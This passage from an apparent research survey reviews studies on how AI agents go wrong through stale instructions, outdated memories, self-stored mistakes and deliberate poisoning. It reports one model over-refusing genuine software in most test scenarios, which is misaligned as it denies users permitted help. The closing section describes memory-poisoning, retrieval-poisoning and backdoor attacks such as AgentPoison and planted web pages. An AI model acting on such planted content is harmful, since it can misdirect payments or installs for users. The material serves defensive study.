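The experiment's design supports this prediction. Every kind of choice appeared in both directions, so the file must sometimes have prescribed the sounder convention. The agents still matched the code in 91.4% of choices, which counted as success because the file was defined as the outdated source. Xu and Wu did not test projects in which the document was right.

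Their figures give a rough break-even point. If agents behave the same way whichever source is right, and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the sentence helps when the code is right in about half of conflicts or more. None of these studies measured how often the code is right. The mistakes may also differ in seriousness, since a mismatched logging style is a nuisance, while copying old code that violates a security rule could do real harm.

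A rule that always favours the code over the documentation would do the most harm when a document states an intention or requirement that the code does not show. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found that descriptions helped an agent only when they contained such information. If the code breaks such a requirement, the document may be the only evidence that the requirement exists. Asking the agent to list inconsistencies helps because a person can then decide whether the code or the document is wrong, but by then the agent has already written the new code.

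Xu and Wu suggest separating rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, while "We use print for progress messages" is a description that a model can check against the code. A line such as "Store prices in whole cents" could be either, so a team would need to mark whether it describes the current code or a change they want.

Deleting a doubtful document is also only a partial solution. Mohammadi and colleagues tested agents on existing code that always showed the better practice. Agents followed that practice in 100% of decisions with a correct written standard, 33% with no standard, and 0% with a stale one.

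### Costs that a success rate hides

A stale path points to something that no longer exists, but a stale convention produces no error message. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) tested three real stale instructions from active projects: a command for running tests, the location of a code file, and a description of how to add a component. Each had been correct until developers moved the code.

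Across 732 runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 small bugs in Claude Code, with the relevant line left stale, corrected or removed. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

| Stale line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

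The file location had no effect because fixing the bugs didn't require that file. By contrast, every fix in the first project ended with running the tests. After the component procedure was removed, some agents guessed the old folder from how the code was organised.

Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whether the test command was correct, stale or removed, so the success rate alone would show no harm. However, Sonnet used 7.8 tool calls per task with the stale command, compared with 5.8 with the correct one. Mehtiyev and colleagues treat this difference as exploratory, and they could not detect an increase in the other cases. Sonnet also used 7.8 calls per task when the command was removed, because it had to work out how to run the tests by itself.

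The stale command could also make a fix appear tested when it wasn't. The old test folder no longer existed, so the command ran no tests and returned an error. But the agents had passed its output through a second command that shortens it, and the system reported that second command's success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale line, the first check after the fix ran no tests.

Agents usually recovered within a few calls, but they left the outdated line in place for the next session. In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, the agent went on to find the right one. Only 21 of the final replies mentioned the mismatch, and none proposed correcting the file. No agent edited the file, though the users' requests covered only the bug. The study used three stale lines and two models from one company, so its rates may not hold elsewhere.

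### Memories that later events invalidate

An agent's memories of a person can go stale without anyone contradicting them. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it should change how the agent answers if the user asks for a commuting plan.

STALE has 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the new message changes the same fact, such as where the user lives. In the other half, it changes a related fact, as the broken leg does. The three tests for each scenario are a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, a request that assumes it does, and a request for help that depends on the new situation but mentions neither fact.

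| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the old fact | 80.5% | 19.8% | 90.0% |
| Assumes the old fact | 22.0% | 0.0% | 76.5% |
| Needs the new fact | 63.0% | 6.3% | 37.5% |
| Overall | 55.2% | 8.7% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the models tested without a separate memory system. It had both messages in its context, so retrieval did not cause its failures. It could usually recognise an outdated fact when asked, but it often accepted the same fact when a request presupposed it. A planning agent faces a similar risk when its subgoal depends on an outdated assumption. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

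Some of the scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who lives in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in their boot, and the expected conclusion is that they have moved, though they might only be travelling.

Most memory systems did not help. With GPT-4o mini, Zep scored 6.0% and mem-0 scored 8.3%, both below the 8.7% the model scored without a memory system. LightMem scored 17.8%. It retrieved the relevant message for 67.8% of the requests that needed the new fact, but even when it had that message, 78.6% of its answers were wrong. Part of the problem arose when LightMem saved new messages. Its search often found the outdated entry, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

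### Dates, replacement and drift detectors

The simplest precaution is to date each entry. A date shows when someone wrote a statement, but not whether it is still true, and the date on a file can be misleading. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' study, developers had edited the files 2, 13 and 4 times since the three lines went stale, so the files would have looked recently maintained. Recording when someone last checked each line would be more useful. A gate can also weigh dates together with other metadata before the planner reads an entry.

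A system can instead replace old entries when new information arrives. Chao and colleagues' CUPMEM compares each new message with stored facts that it might affect. It either keeps each old fact, marks it as stale, replaces it, or records that the current state is unknown. The planner receives only facts marked as current, along with warnings about the rest. As the table shows, this greatly improved GPT-4o mini's answers to requests that assumed an old fact. But the system still failed most tests that needed the new fact in a plan or recommendation, and Gemini did better on those tests without CUPMEM.

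Replacing old entries works only if the system recognises which ones a new entry affects. *PACMI* (2026) addresses this by storing links between entries that depend on each other, so that a change to one can invalidate the others. But its benchmark of 100 cases supplies these links in advance, so it doesn't test whether an agent can find them in its own records. Every case also uses a chain of two steps. Outdated entries may be worth keeping as history. For example, a memory that someone cycles to work could become useful again after their broken leg heals.

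Drift detectors look for changes in the world that a document doesn't reflect. Vasilopoulos's detector runs at the start of each session. It uses a list of the source files each specification covers, and warns the agent when those files have changed recently but the specification hasn't. It can't determine whether a change made the specification wrong, so harmless changes can trigger warnings. It can also miss a stale line if a developer edits another part of the specification at the same time. Vasilopoulos spent one to two hours a week maintaining the documents.

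Checking names and paths directly is more precise but covers less. Mehtiyev and colleagues found their three cases with the help of a script that looked for paths that no longer existed. Such a script can miss a stale convention, because every path may still exist. Neither kind of detector can detect a change outside the project. If a payment company changes how its service works, the project's files stay the same, and the agent may learn of the change only by checking again before it acts.

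## Mistakes the agent stores and later repeats

An agent that saves its own attempts also saves its mistakes. Suppose it has to pick up a vase and examine it under a desk lamp, but it switches on the lamp without picking up the vase. If it stores this attempt as a success, the record is wrong from the start, unlike a stale instruction, which was once correct. A later search for a similar task may return the record. The agent then copies the steps and fails in the same way, and each repetition adds another record containing the same mistake.

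### Experience-following

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this loop in three agents running on GPT-4o mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records and retrieves four past tasks with their solutions. AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next few seconds and retrieves one past task. The CIC-IoT agent identifies types of attack from measurements of network traffic and retrieves three past tasks.

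When a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output usually resembled the retrieved output too, a pattern the researchers call experience-following. For EHRAgent, they compared tasks by cosine similarity and outputs with a program that detects copied code. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern in AgentDriver.

This correlation doesn't prove that the agents were copying, because similar tasks often have similar solutions whether or not the agent reads the record. Xiong and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they changed the record and checked whether the agent's success changed.

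### Four rules for adding memories

Each agent started with 100 or 180 records and worked through a long series of tasks under four rules for storing its attempts. The first rule stored nothing, the second stored every attempt, and the third stored attempts that a language model judged successful. The fourth stored only attempts that agreed with the known correct answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. The table shows the success rate, with the final number of records in brackets.

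| Rule | EHRAgent (2,392 tasks) | AgentDriver (2,000 tasks) | CIC-IoT (1,200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Model as judge | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Check against the answer | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing for EHRAgent and AgentDriver. For CIC-IoT the difference was three tasks.

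EHRAgent's only check on an attempt before storing it was the agent's own signal that it had finished. It stored about 1,780 attempts this way, but the agent solved only about 750 tasks, so more than half of the added records must have been wrong. Accuracy was still nearly twice as high as with the fixed memory. When EHRAgent stored every attempt, about 86% of the added records were wrong, and accuracy fell below that of the fixed memory. Evidently, a memory with many mistakes can still help if enough of its records are right.

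AgentDriver used a separate model to judge whether a path headed towards the goal, stayed on the road and avoided collisions. A path also had to be close to the correct one to count as a success, but the judge did not check this. It admitted at least 240 paths to memory that were not close enough, and AgentDriver did worse than with a fixed memory of 180 correct paths.

### Error propagation

Xiong and colleagues then tested how the errors affected performance by having AgentDriver retrieve the same records as before, but with the correct path in place of the agent's own. Success was higher from the start. When the agent stored everything or relied on the model judge, the gap between the two versions widened during the run, which suggests that bad paths were leading to more bad paths, an effect the researchers call error propagation.

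Under the strict rule, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own paths than with the correct ones. In another test, the researchers added random errors to AgentDriver's starting records. Its success rate dropped within 500 tasks, even though it stored nothing new.

### Deleting records

A system can also remove bad records later. Xiong and colleagues tested two deletion rules, separately and together. One deleted records that the agent rarely retrieved, and the other deleted records that it had retrieved at least five times with poor results on average. The printed formula for the combination deletes a record only when both rules apply, but the combination left fewer records than either rule alone, so the system probably deleted records that met either one.

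The table shows success rates when the same evaluator, either the model judge or the known answer, controlled both addition and deletion.

| Records deleted | EHRAgent: judge | EHRAgent: answer | AgentDriver: judge | AgentDriver: answer | CIC-IoT: judge | CIC-IoT: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 38.9% | 37.0% | 50.9% | 60.7% | 63.3% |
| Rarely retrieved | 30.3% | 39.0% | 36.4% | 50.9% | 59.6% | 61.8% |
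| Poor results | 32.0% | 42.7% | 34.0% | 51.8% | 53.1% | 67.7% |
| Both rules | 29.5% | 42.9% | 35.6% | 49.8% | 53.8% | 63.5% |

Deleting rarely retrieved records saved a lot of space with little loss of accuracy. When the system knew the correct answers, this cut EHRAgent's store from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy. Deleting records with poor results helped all three agents when the system knew the correct answers. With the model judge, however, the CIC-IoT agent succeeded on about 90 fewer of 1,200 tasks, presumably because the judge marked some successes as failures, which led to good records being deleted.

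Some of the deleted records may have been correct. In EHRAgent, many had closely matched the new task but led to quite different code. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay and argue that such records give the agent little guidance.

### How a wrong rule can come back

Many agents also store rules that a model has inferred from trajectories. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong rule could survive its own deletion. They separate the store of trajectories $M$ from the store of abstractions $S$. After task $n$, the agent adds the task $x_n$, the trajectory $e_n$ and the outcome $y_n$ to the first store:

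$$M_{n+1} = M_n \cup \{(x_n, e_n, y_n)\}.$$

A model infers a set of new rules $A_n$ from the available trajectories, and an update procedure $U$ decides how to combine them with the old ones:

$$S_{n+1} = U(S_n, A_n; M_{n+1}).$$

The procedure might add every new rule, merge similar ones or delete those that seem harmful. But deleting a rule from $S$ doesn't change the trajectories in $M$ that the agent produced while following it. A model that later reads those trajectories may infer the same wrong rule again:

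$$s_{\text{old}} \rightarrow e \rightarrow H \rightarrow s_{\text{new}}.$$

Here $H$ is the set of trajectories the model reads when it writes the new rule. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. In error propagation, by contrast, the agent reuses the original faulty record.

Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, keeps $S$ empty. The agent stores every trajectory with its outcome, and a model writes new guidance for each task when needed. The system discards that guidance after the task.

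### One wrong rule in three tasks

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines a mistaken rule that ExpeL inferred from several successful attempts in ALFWorld. Under this rule, a lamp task is complete once the lamp is on and the object is beside it or in the agent's hand, but the agent actually has to be holding the object. In one of the source attempts, the lamp was on beside a pencil for several turns, and the task ended only when the agent picked the pencil up. An agent that followed the rule later failed a task with a vase that it could solve without memory.

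The next table continues this case. The original rule and the failure with the vase are real, and the rest is invented.

| Task | Stored rules | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Examine a pencil | The agent succeeds. A model infers and stores the wrong rule. | The agent succeeds and stores the trajectory, but no rule. |
| Examine a vase | The agent follows the rule, leaves the vase on the desk and fails. A model blames the distance and stores a new rule: "Put the object closer to the lamp." | A model reads the pencil trajectory and may infer the same wrong rule. If so, the agent fails. The system discards the rule but keeps the failed trajectory. |
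| Examine a book | Someone has deleted the first rule. The agent retrieves the second one, puts the book beside the lamp and fails. | A model compares the pencil and vase trajectories. It has another chance to notice that only the pencil task included a pickup, though it may miss this again. |

Anti-Persistence therefore doesn't guarantee a correct rule. It makes the model work from the evidence each time, and the evidence now includes a failure.

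### How Anti-Persistence chooses its guidance

The system can use past trajectories in four ways. It can pass them to the agent unchanged, extract patterns of actions from successful ones, draft a higher-level strategy from successful ones, or write warnings based on failed ones. To choose, it looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and checks how well each method worked. Each method $m$ gets the score

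$$\text{score}(m) = \bar r_m + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_m}},$$

where $\bar r_m$ is the method's average reward, $N$ is the number of similar tasks found, $n_m$ is how many of them used this method, and $c$ controls how much the system experiments. The average gives more weight to tasks that are recent or especially similar. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus a small penalty if writing the guidance took an extra model call.

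In an invented example from Wang and colleagues, the agent has to heat an egg. Two of ten similar tasks used warnings, with an average reward of 0.65. With $c = 0.5$, the second term is about 0.54, so warnings score 1.19, compared with 0.84 for strategies and 0.64 for unchanged trajectories. The system therefore writes warnings, including one against heating an object before picking it up.

### Results by model and benchmark

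Wang and colleagues ran each method for ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then tested it on new tasks without letting it update its memory. They used three open models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, and averaged the results over three runs. ReAct has no memory of earlier tasks. Reflexion stores written reflections on past attempts, and AutoRefine scores its stored skills and prunes the weakest.

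| Model and benchmark | ReAct | Reflexion | ExpeL | AutoRefine | Trajectories | Abstractions | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 46.7% | 7.2% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | **54.7%** |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | **46.3%** |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 22.8% | 5.0% | 15.3% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | **30.6%** |
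| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% | 83.7% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | **96.0%** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 47.3% | 40.7% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | **54.0%** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 33.9% | 32.8% | 27.8% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | **52.6%** |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | **98.0%** | 96.7% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3% | 50.0% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | **53.3%** |
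| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 44.5% | 51.3% | 43.3% | 51.7% | 46.7% | **56.3%** | 54.1% |

Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine settings. Its average was 59.9%, against 53.5% for stored trajectories and 49.0% for stored abstractions. In the other two settings, both with Gemma, Reflexion led by about one task on ALFWorld and the combined store led by about one task on ScienceWorld.

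ExpeL did worse than an agent with no memory in three settings. With Llama on ALFWorld, it solved 7.2% of tasks, compared with 29.3% for ReAct. But Lee and colleagues found that, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ExpeL raised success on ALFWorld's unseen tasks from 94.3% to 98.0%.

Some of the worst results may be due mainly to Llama stopping too early rather than to wrong rules. With both kinds of memory, it made 1.15 model calls per ScienceWorld task, compared with 5.25 with trajectories alone.

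### Is the wrong rule really inferred again?

Anti-Persistence discards its rules and also chooses guidance to suit the task, so either could explain its advantage over stored trajectories. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a version that wrote the same kinds of guidance but stored it for later use.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
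| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the guidance lowered success in all four settings. But this could be because the agent reused old guidance directly, without inferring any rule again.

The evidence for re-inference itself is only associational. The researchers flagged an abstraction if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, new abstractions were more likely to be flagged if their source trajectories came from an agent using a flagged one, by as much as 55 points with Llama on ALFWorld.

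Task difficulty could explain this without any inherited error. If a type of task is difficult, both an existing abstraction about it and a new one drawn from it will often appear alongside failures. The researchers also didn't compare the content of parent and descendant abstractions, report the group sizes, or check the totals against detailed logs.

Stronger evidence that stored errors persist comes from models that have long-term memory but are not planning agents. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traced how errors spread through multi-turn exchanges with these models, both through memory updates and through questions and feedback. Repairing the memory path stopped more of the later errors than repairing the other path, and repairing both nearly eliminated them.

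A small experiment also suggests that a wrong rule may do little immediate damage. On 30 AppWorld tasks, which involve operating everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% without skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with deliberately incorrect ones, which is only about one task fewer than without skills.

### Rewriting correct lessons until they are wrong

Stored lessons can go wrong even when the experience behind them is sound. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write lessons from correct solutions to ARC-AGI puzzles and keep revising them. On 33 puzzles the model could solve without memory, it averaged 58.5% without lessons, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles, and 38.5% after ten.

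Accuracy also varied with how the model was allowed to update its memory. It was 43.2% when the model could rewrite old lessons, 64.0% when it could add and delete lessons but not edit them, and 70.0% when it could only add lessons and couldn't see the old ones. With the original trajectories and no lessons, accuracy was 76.6%. Rewriting often removed the conditions under which a lesson applied, so advice for one type of task spread to others.

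Stronger models had the same problem. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. When it managed its own memory, it reached 80% but fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still better than its score without memory.

These results support keeping trajectories, but not necessarily discarding every lesson. WikiTrace, a system by Lee and colleagues, keeps both and links each lesson to the attempt it came from. The agent can open that attempt when the lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failure. An agent with the lamp rule could therefore have looked up the pencil attempt and seen that the rule was wrong.

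Across eight sets of tasks, WikiTrace averaged 90.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same lessons without links and 79.5% for no memory. With WikiTrace, the agent failed on 4.5% of the tasks it usually solved without memory, compared with 6.5% for lessons without links. When rerun without memory, it failed on 9.7% of those tasks, so a single failure after adding memory is weak evidence that the memory caused it.

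### What an admission test needs to know

An admission test decides what may enter the store. If the system stores lessons, checking whether the attempt succeeded is not enough, because the model can draw a false rule from a genuine success, as it did in the pencil attempt.

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, check the lesson itself before storing it. In their framework, execute-distill-verify (EDV), two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four attempts and proposes lessons. The first two models then review each lesson separately, and the system stores it only if both approve. All three models rely on the task's rules, the attempts and feedback from tools, without access to the correct answer or an official verdict on the attempts.

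EDV aims to prevent what the researchers call the self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes a mistake and then writes a lesson that justifies it. In their example, an agent tries to pay for a flight change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the system rejects the payment, the agent concludes that its steps were in the wrong order and writes a lesson to reorder them and try the certificate again.

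Human annotators checking lessons from retail customer-service tasks found this kind of error in 22% of lessons when an agent reflected on its own attempt, and in 5% with EDV. The next table shows how different review rules performed on one set of proposed lessons.

| Review rule | Correct lessons kept | Incorrect lessons rejected | Share of kept lessons that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |
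| First reviewer only | 90% | 60% | 90.0% |
| Second reviewer only | 88% | 68% | 91.7% |
| Both must approve | 82% | 88% | 96.5% |

The reviewers seem to have made different mistakes. The first approved 40% of the incorrect lessons and the second 32%. Both approved 12% of them, close to the roughly 13% expected if their errors were independent. Two copies of one model might both approve more of them.

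Zhu and colleagues also tested how a bad lesson affects new tasks. They picked cases in which the agent retrieved a lesson with a confirmed error, and ran 60 attempts under each of three conditions. The agent made the error in 50% of attempts with the lesson, but still made it in 30% with the lesson removed and 20% with it corrected. Task success was 40%, 55% and 65%, respectively.

On new customer-service tasks, the agent succeeded 76.4% of the time without memory, 76.5% with lessons from its own reflection and 85.1% with EDV's lessons. The final review accounts for only part of this gain. On retail tasks the agent had seen before, adding the review raised success from 87.1% to 88.6%.

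Other systems judge the attempt using whatever the agent can observe. In *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a model reads the attempt along with exit codes, public test results and visible confirmations. It scores whether the task was completed, whether the evidence agrees, whether the actions worked and whether the experience would generalise. A lesson becomes active only if its score is at least 0.70 and the model's confidence is at least 0.60. MemGuard keeps these values with the lesson and uses them again when it retrieves, merges or archives records. In all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it did better than a version that used the values only to admit lessons.

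In *ENGRAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model on its records and then remove some of them from the store, so they need more information. They first compare the trained model without retrieval to the original model with retrieval, on held-back steps with a known correct action.

| Method | What it needs to know about success |
|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues' strict rule | The correct answer to every task |
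| ENGRAM | The outcomes of attempts, and correct actions for some held-back steps |
| Anti-Persistence and WikiTrace | Whether each attempt succeeded |
| MemGuard | Signs of success that the agent can observe |
| EDV | The task's rules, several attempts and feedback from tools |
| EHRAgent's own signal | Only that the agent thinks it has finished |

A simulator can report whether an attempt succeeded, but a real user may never tell the agent that it bought the wrong item. Anti-Persistence admits every trajectory without filtering, but it uses the outcomes to separate successes from failures and to choose its guidance. If a model judge wrongly labelled the failed vase attempt a success, the system could offer it as an example to imitate. The experiments used only true outcomes. Repeating them with a known share of the labels reversed would show how much the method depends on accurate labels.

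## Content planted to change what the agent does

Poisoning means placing content in a store, or in a source that feeds it, to change an agent's later behaviour. Stale documents and stored mistakes mislead an agent by accident, whereas an attacker chooses what the search will find and what the agent should do with it. O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026) explains that a prompt injection is a threat only while a session is active, but an agent may act on a poisoned memory weeks later.

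### Who can write to a store

| Way in | What the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the store or its source | Permission to edit | An employee adds a false page to the company's manuals |
| Ordinary use of a shared agent | A user account | One user's requests leave records that the agent retrieves for another user |
| Content that the agent reads and saves | A web page, email or document that the agent will open | The agent reads an email during a task and stores part of it as a memory |

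Attackers can easily get direct access when the source is public. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that attackers could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A shared agent can be vulnerable even without such access. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) presents an attack in which any user can plant harmful records through queries alone. The attack depends on users sharing one memory, so giving each user a separate memory would block it.

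The third attack route requires the least access. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can only leave content where the agent will find it, and who cannot read or edit the agent's memory, see its reasoning or send messages as the user. The attack works only if the agent then saves that content, retrieves it during a later task and acts on it.

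### Planted instructions and planted facts

Suppose an agent reads a company's email and pays its invoices. An attacker could send an email that orders the agent to make all future payments to a certain account, or one that states that a supplier has changed banks. Either email could lead to the same wrong payment.

The order is easier to recognise because email isn't a legitimate source of standing instructions for an agent. Training on the instruction hierarchy also teaches models to ignore commands in sources like email. The false fact is harder to spot because the agent is supposed to use facts from its email, and this one is worded as an honest supplier might word it. To find out that it is false, someone has to check it against information from elsewhere, for example by phoning the supplier.

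### Early attacks on stores

In Zou and colleagues' attack, the attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds a few texts containing false facts to the store. In the harder of two settings, the attacker cannot read the store, query the language model or find out which search model the system uses. Each planted text has to rank high enough for the search to return it, and it has to make the model give the wrong answer when the model reads no other text.

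The attack succeeded on 97% of the chosen questions with five planted texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones. A large store offers little protection because only the top few results reach the model. If the search returns five texts, all of them could be planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later reduced the number of planted texts needed to one per question.

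In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked agents that drive cars, answer questions and work with health records. They planted records of past tasks that ended in a harmful action, such as a sudden stop. The search favours these records only when a request contains a phrase the attacker chose, so the agent otherwise behaves normally. The attack exploits experience-following, an agent's tendency to copy the records it retrieves.

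The planted records made up less than 0.1% of each store. When a request contained the phrase, the search returned them 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. The attack's assumptions are demanding. The attacker needs write access to part of the store and knowledge of the embedding model, although the attack also transferred to other embedding models. The phrase must also appear in a request, which an outsider may be unable to arrange.

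### False and misleading web pages

Anyone can publish on the web, so an agent that searches it will find some poor content even without a deliberate attack. *SafeSearch* (2025) collected 8,933 websites from Google results and flagged 380 of them (4.3%) as probable content farms, which publish low-value articles to attract search traffic.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compared planted instructions with planted evidence. They gave 13 models 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one or three of the ten search results with fabricated pages promoting a product or service. They counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended the promoted product or service.

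| What the attacker planted | Average success |
|---|---|
| An instruction hidden in a page's code | 0.3% |
| False evidence hidden in a page's code | 2.4% |
| A false search summary for a neutral page | 1.2% |
| One page from an invented institution | 14.2% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| Three pages that cite one another, starting from an invented authority | 37.2% |

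The models almost never followed hidden instructions, but they often accepted false evidence. False evidence misled Gemini 3 Flash 39% of the time when it came from one apparent source, 55% with two and 77% with three, while repeating a single source made little difference. If an agent treats agreement between sources as confirmation, one person can mislead it by publishing several pages that appear to be independent.

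The attack success rate ranged from 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. These rates apply only when the attacker has already got the planted pages into the search results, so they overstate the risk from an average page.

A smaller test shows how a false recommendation can lead to an action. Chen and colleagues asked two models to recommend skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, in ten scenarios. When planted pages promoted a skill that did not exist, GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install it in all ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, but it was also overly cautious, rejecting OpenClaw itself or its genuine skills in eight of the ten scenarios when there were no planted pages.

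A false page can still mislead an agent that does longer research. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to two open-source agents, each running on three models. When the researchers planted one false document among the sources, an average of 54.7% of the reports endorsed the false conclusion they had chosen, compared with none when they planted nothing.

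The models could recognise these documents as misleading when asked. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models, including the three that ran the agents, all judged it misleading after searching for evidence. The agents accepted the same documents as sources because nothing in their task required them to check. When the agent received more than one document per task, the success rate was 40.5% if they arrived before it started its research and 85.5% if they arrived just before it wrote the report. A planning agent that retrieves something just before an irreversible step has equally little opportunity to find contrary evidence.

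Planted content can mislead an agent even when it is true, so fact-checking would not catch it. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added factual documents that answered a slightly different question from the one the agent was working on. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by as much as 17.3. This is the distractor problem again, but with distractors written on purpose.

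### Following planted content through memory

A false page affects one task unless the agent saves something from it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the agent does. Their benchmark has 155 trajectories, each a series of 3 to 60 separate tasks. The tasks come from AgentDojo's four environments. The agent starts every task with a fresh context but keeps its memory from earlier tasks.

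In the main tests, the researchers plant text in one tool result during the first task, and the attacker does nothing more. The aim might be to get the agent to make an unrequested payment, send an unsolicited email or recommend a particular hotel. After each task, the memory system saves information it classes as useful. Before the next task, it retrieves memories and adds them to the prompt. The planted text can therefore affect later tasks only through memory.

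Yang and colleagues measure storage, retrieval and action separately. Storage is the share of runs in which the planted content is in memory after the first task. Retrieval is the share of later tasks in which it reaches the agent's context. Action is the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The next table covers the 93 trajectories that stay within one environment, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and planted text not tuned to the memory system.

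| Memory system | What it keeps | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on when retrieved | Acted on in all later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on whole sessions | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full records | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% |
| Letta | A core memory that is always visible, plus searchable archives | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% |
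| Mem0 | Short facts that a model extracts | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% |
| Graphiti | A graph of facts, plus full records | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. For A-MEM,

$$P(\text{acted on}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved}) = 0.8984 \times 0.2339 \approx 0.21.$$

Out of 1,000 later tasks, the agent would retrieve planted content in about 898 and act on it in about 210. It ignored the content roughly three out of every four times it retrieved it, but it usually retrieved the same content again in the next task.

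The attack succeeded at least once in 45.70% of A-MEM's runs, most of which had five or ten tasks. If every later task carried an independent 21% risk, the attack would succeed at least once in 61% of the five-task runs and 88% of the ten-task runs. The successes must therefore have clustered in certain runs, perhaps because some of the attacker's goals fitted the user's tasks better than others.

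### Why Graphiti and Mem0 score lower

Graphiti stored the planted content almost every time but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. It keeps a full record of each session, but its search returns short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the planted text appeared word for word in the full record but in none of the retrieved facts.

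Mem0 lost more of the planted text at the start, when a model extracts facts from each session before saving them. In about 39% of runs, none of the text survived. When the agent did retrieve some of it, the agent acted on it less often than with the other systems, possibly because the extraction had removed details or weakened the wording.

Neither system was designed to block attacks, and an attacker can adapt to them. When Yang and colleagues tuned the planted text to each memory system, the share of later tasks affected rose from 7.90% to 21.02% with Mem0, from 21.02% to 44.01% with A-MEM, and from 15.30% to 46.26% with Letta. With Graphiti, it rose only from 7.76% to 9.31%. Graphiti also had the lowest rate with each of the other three models they tested.

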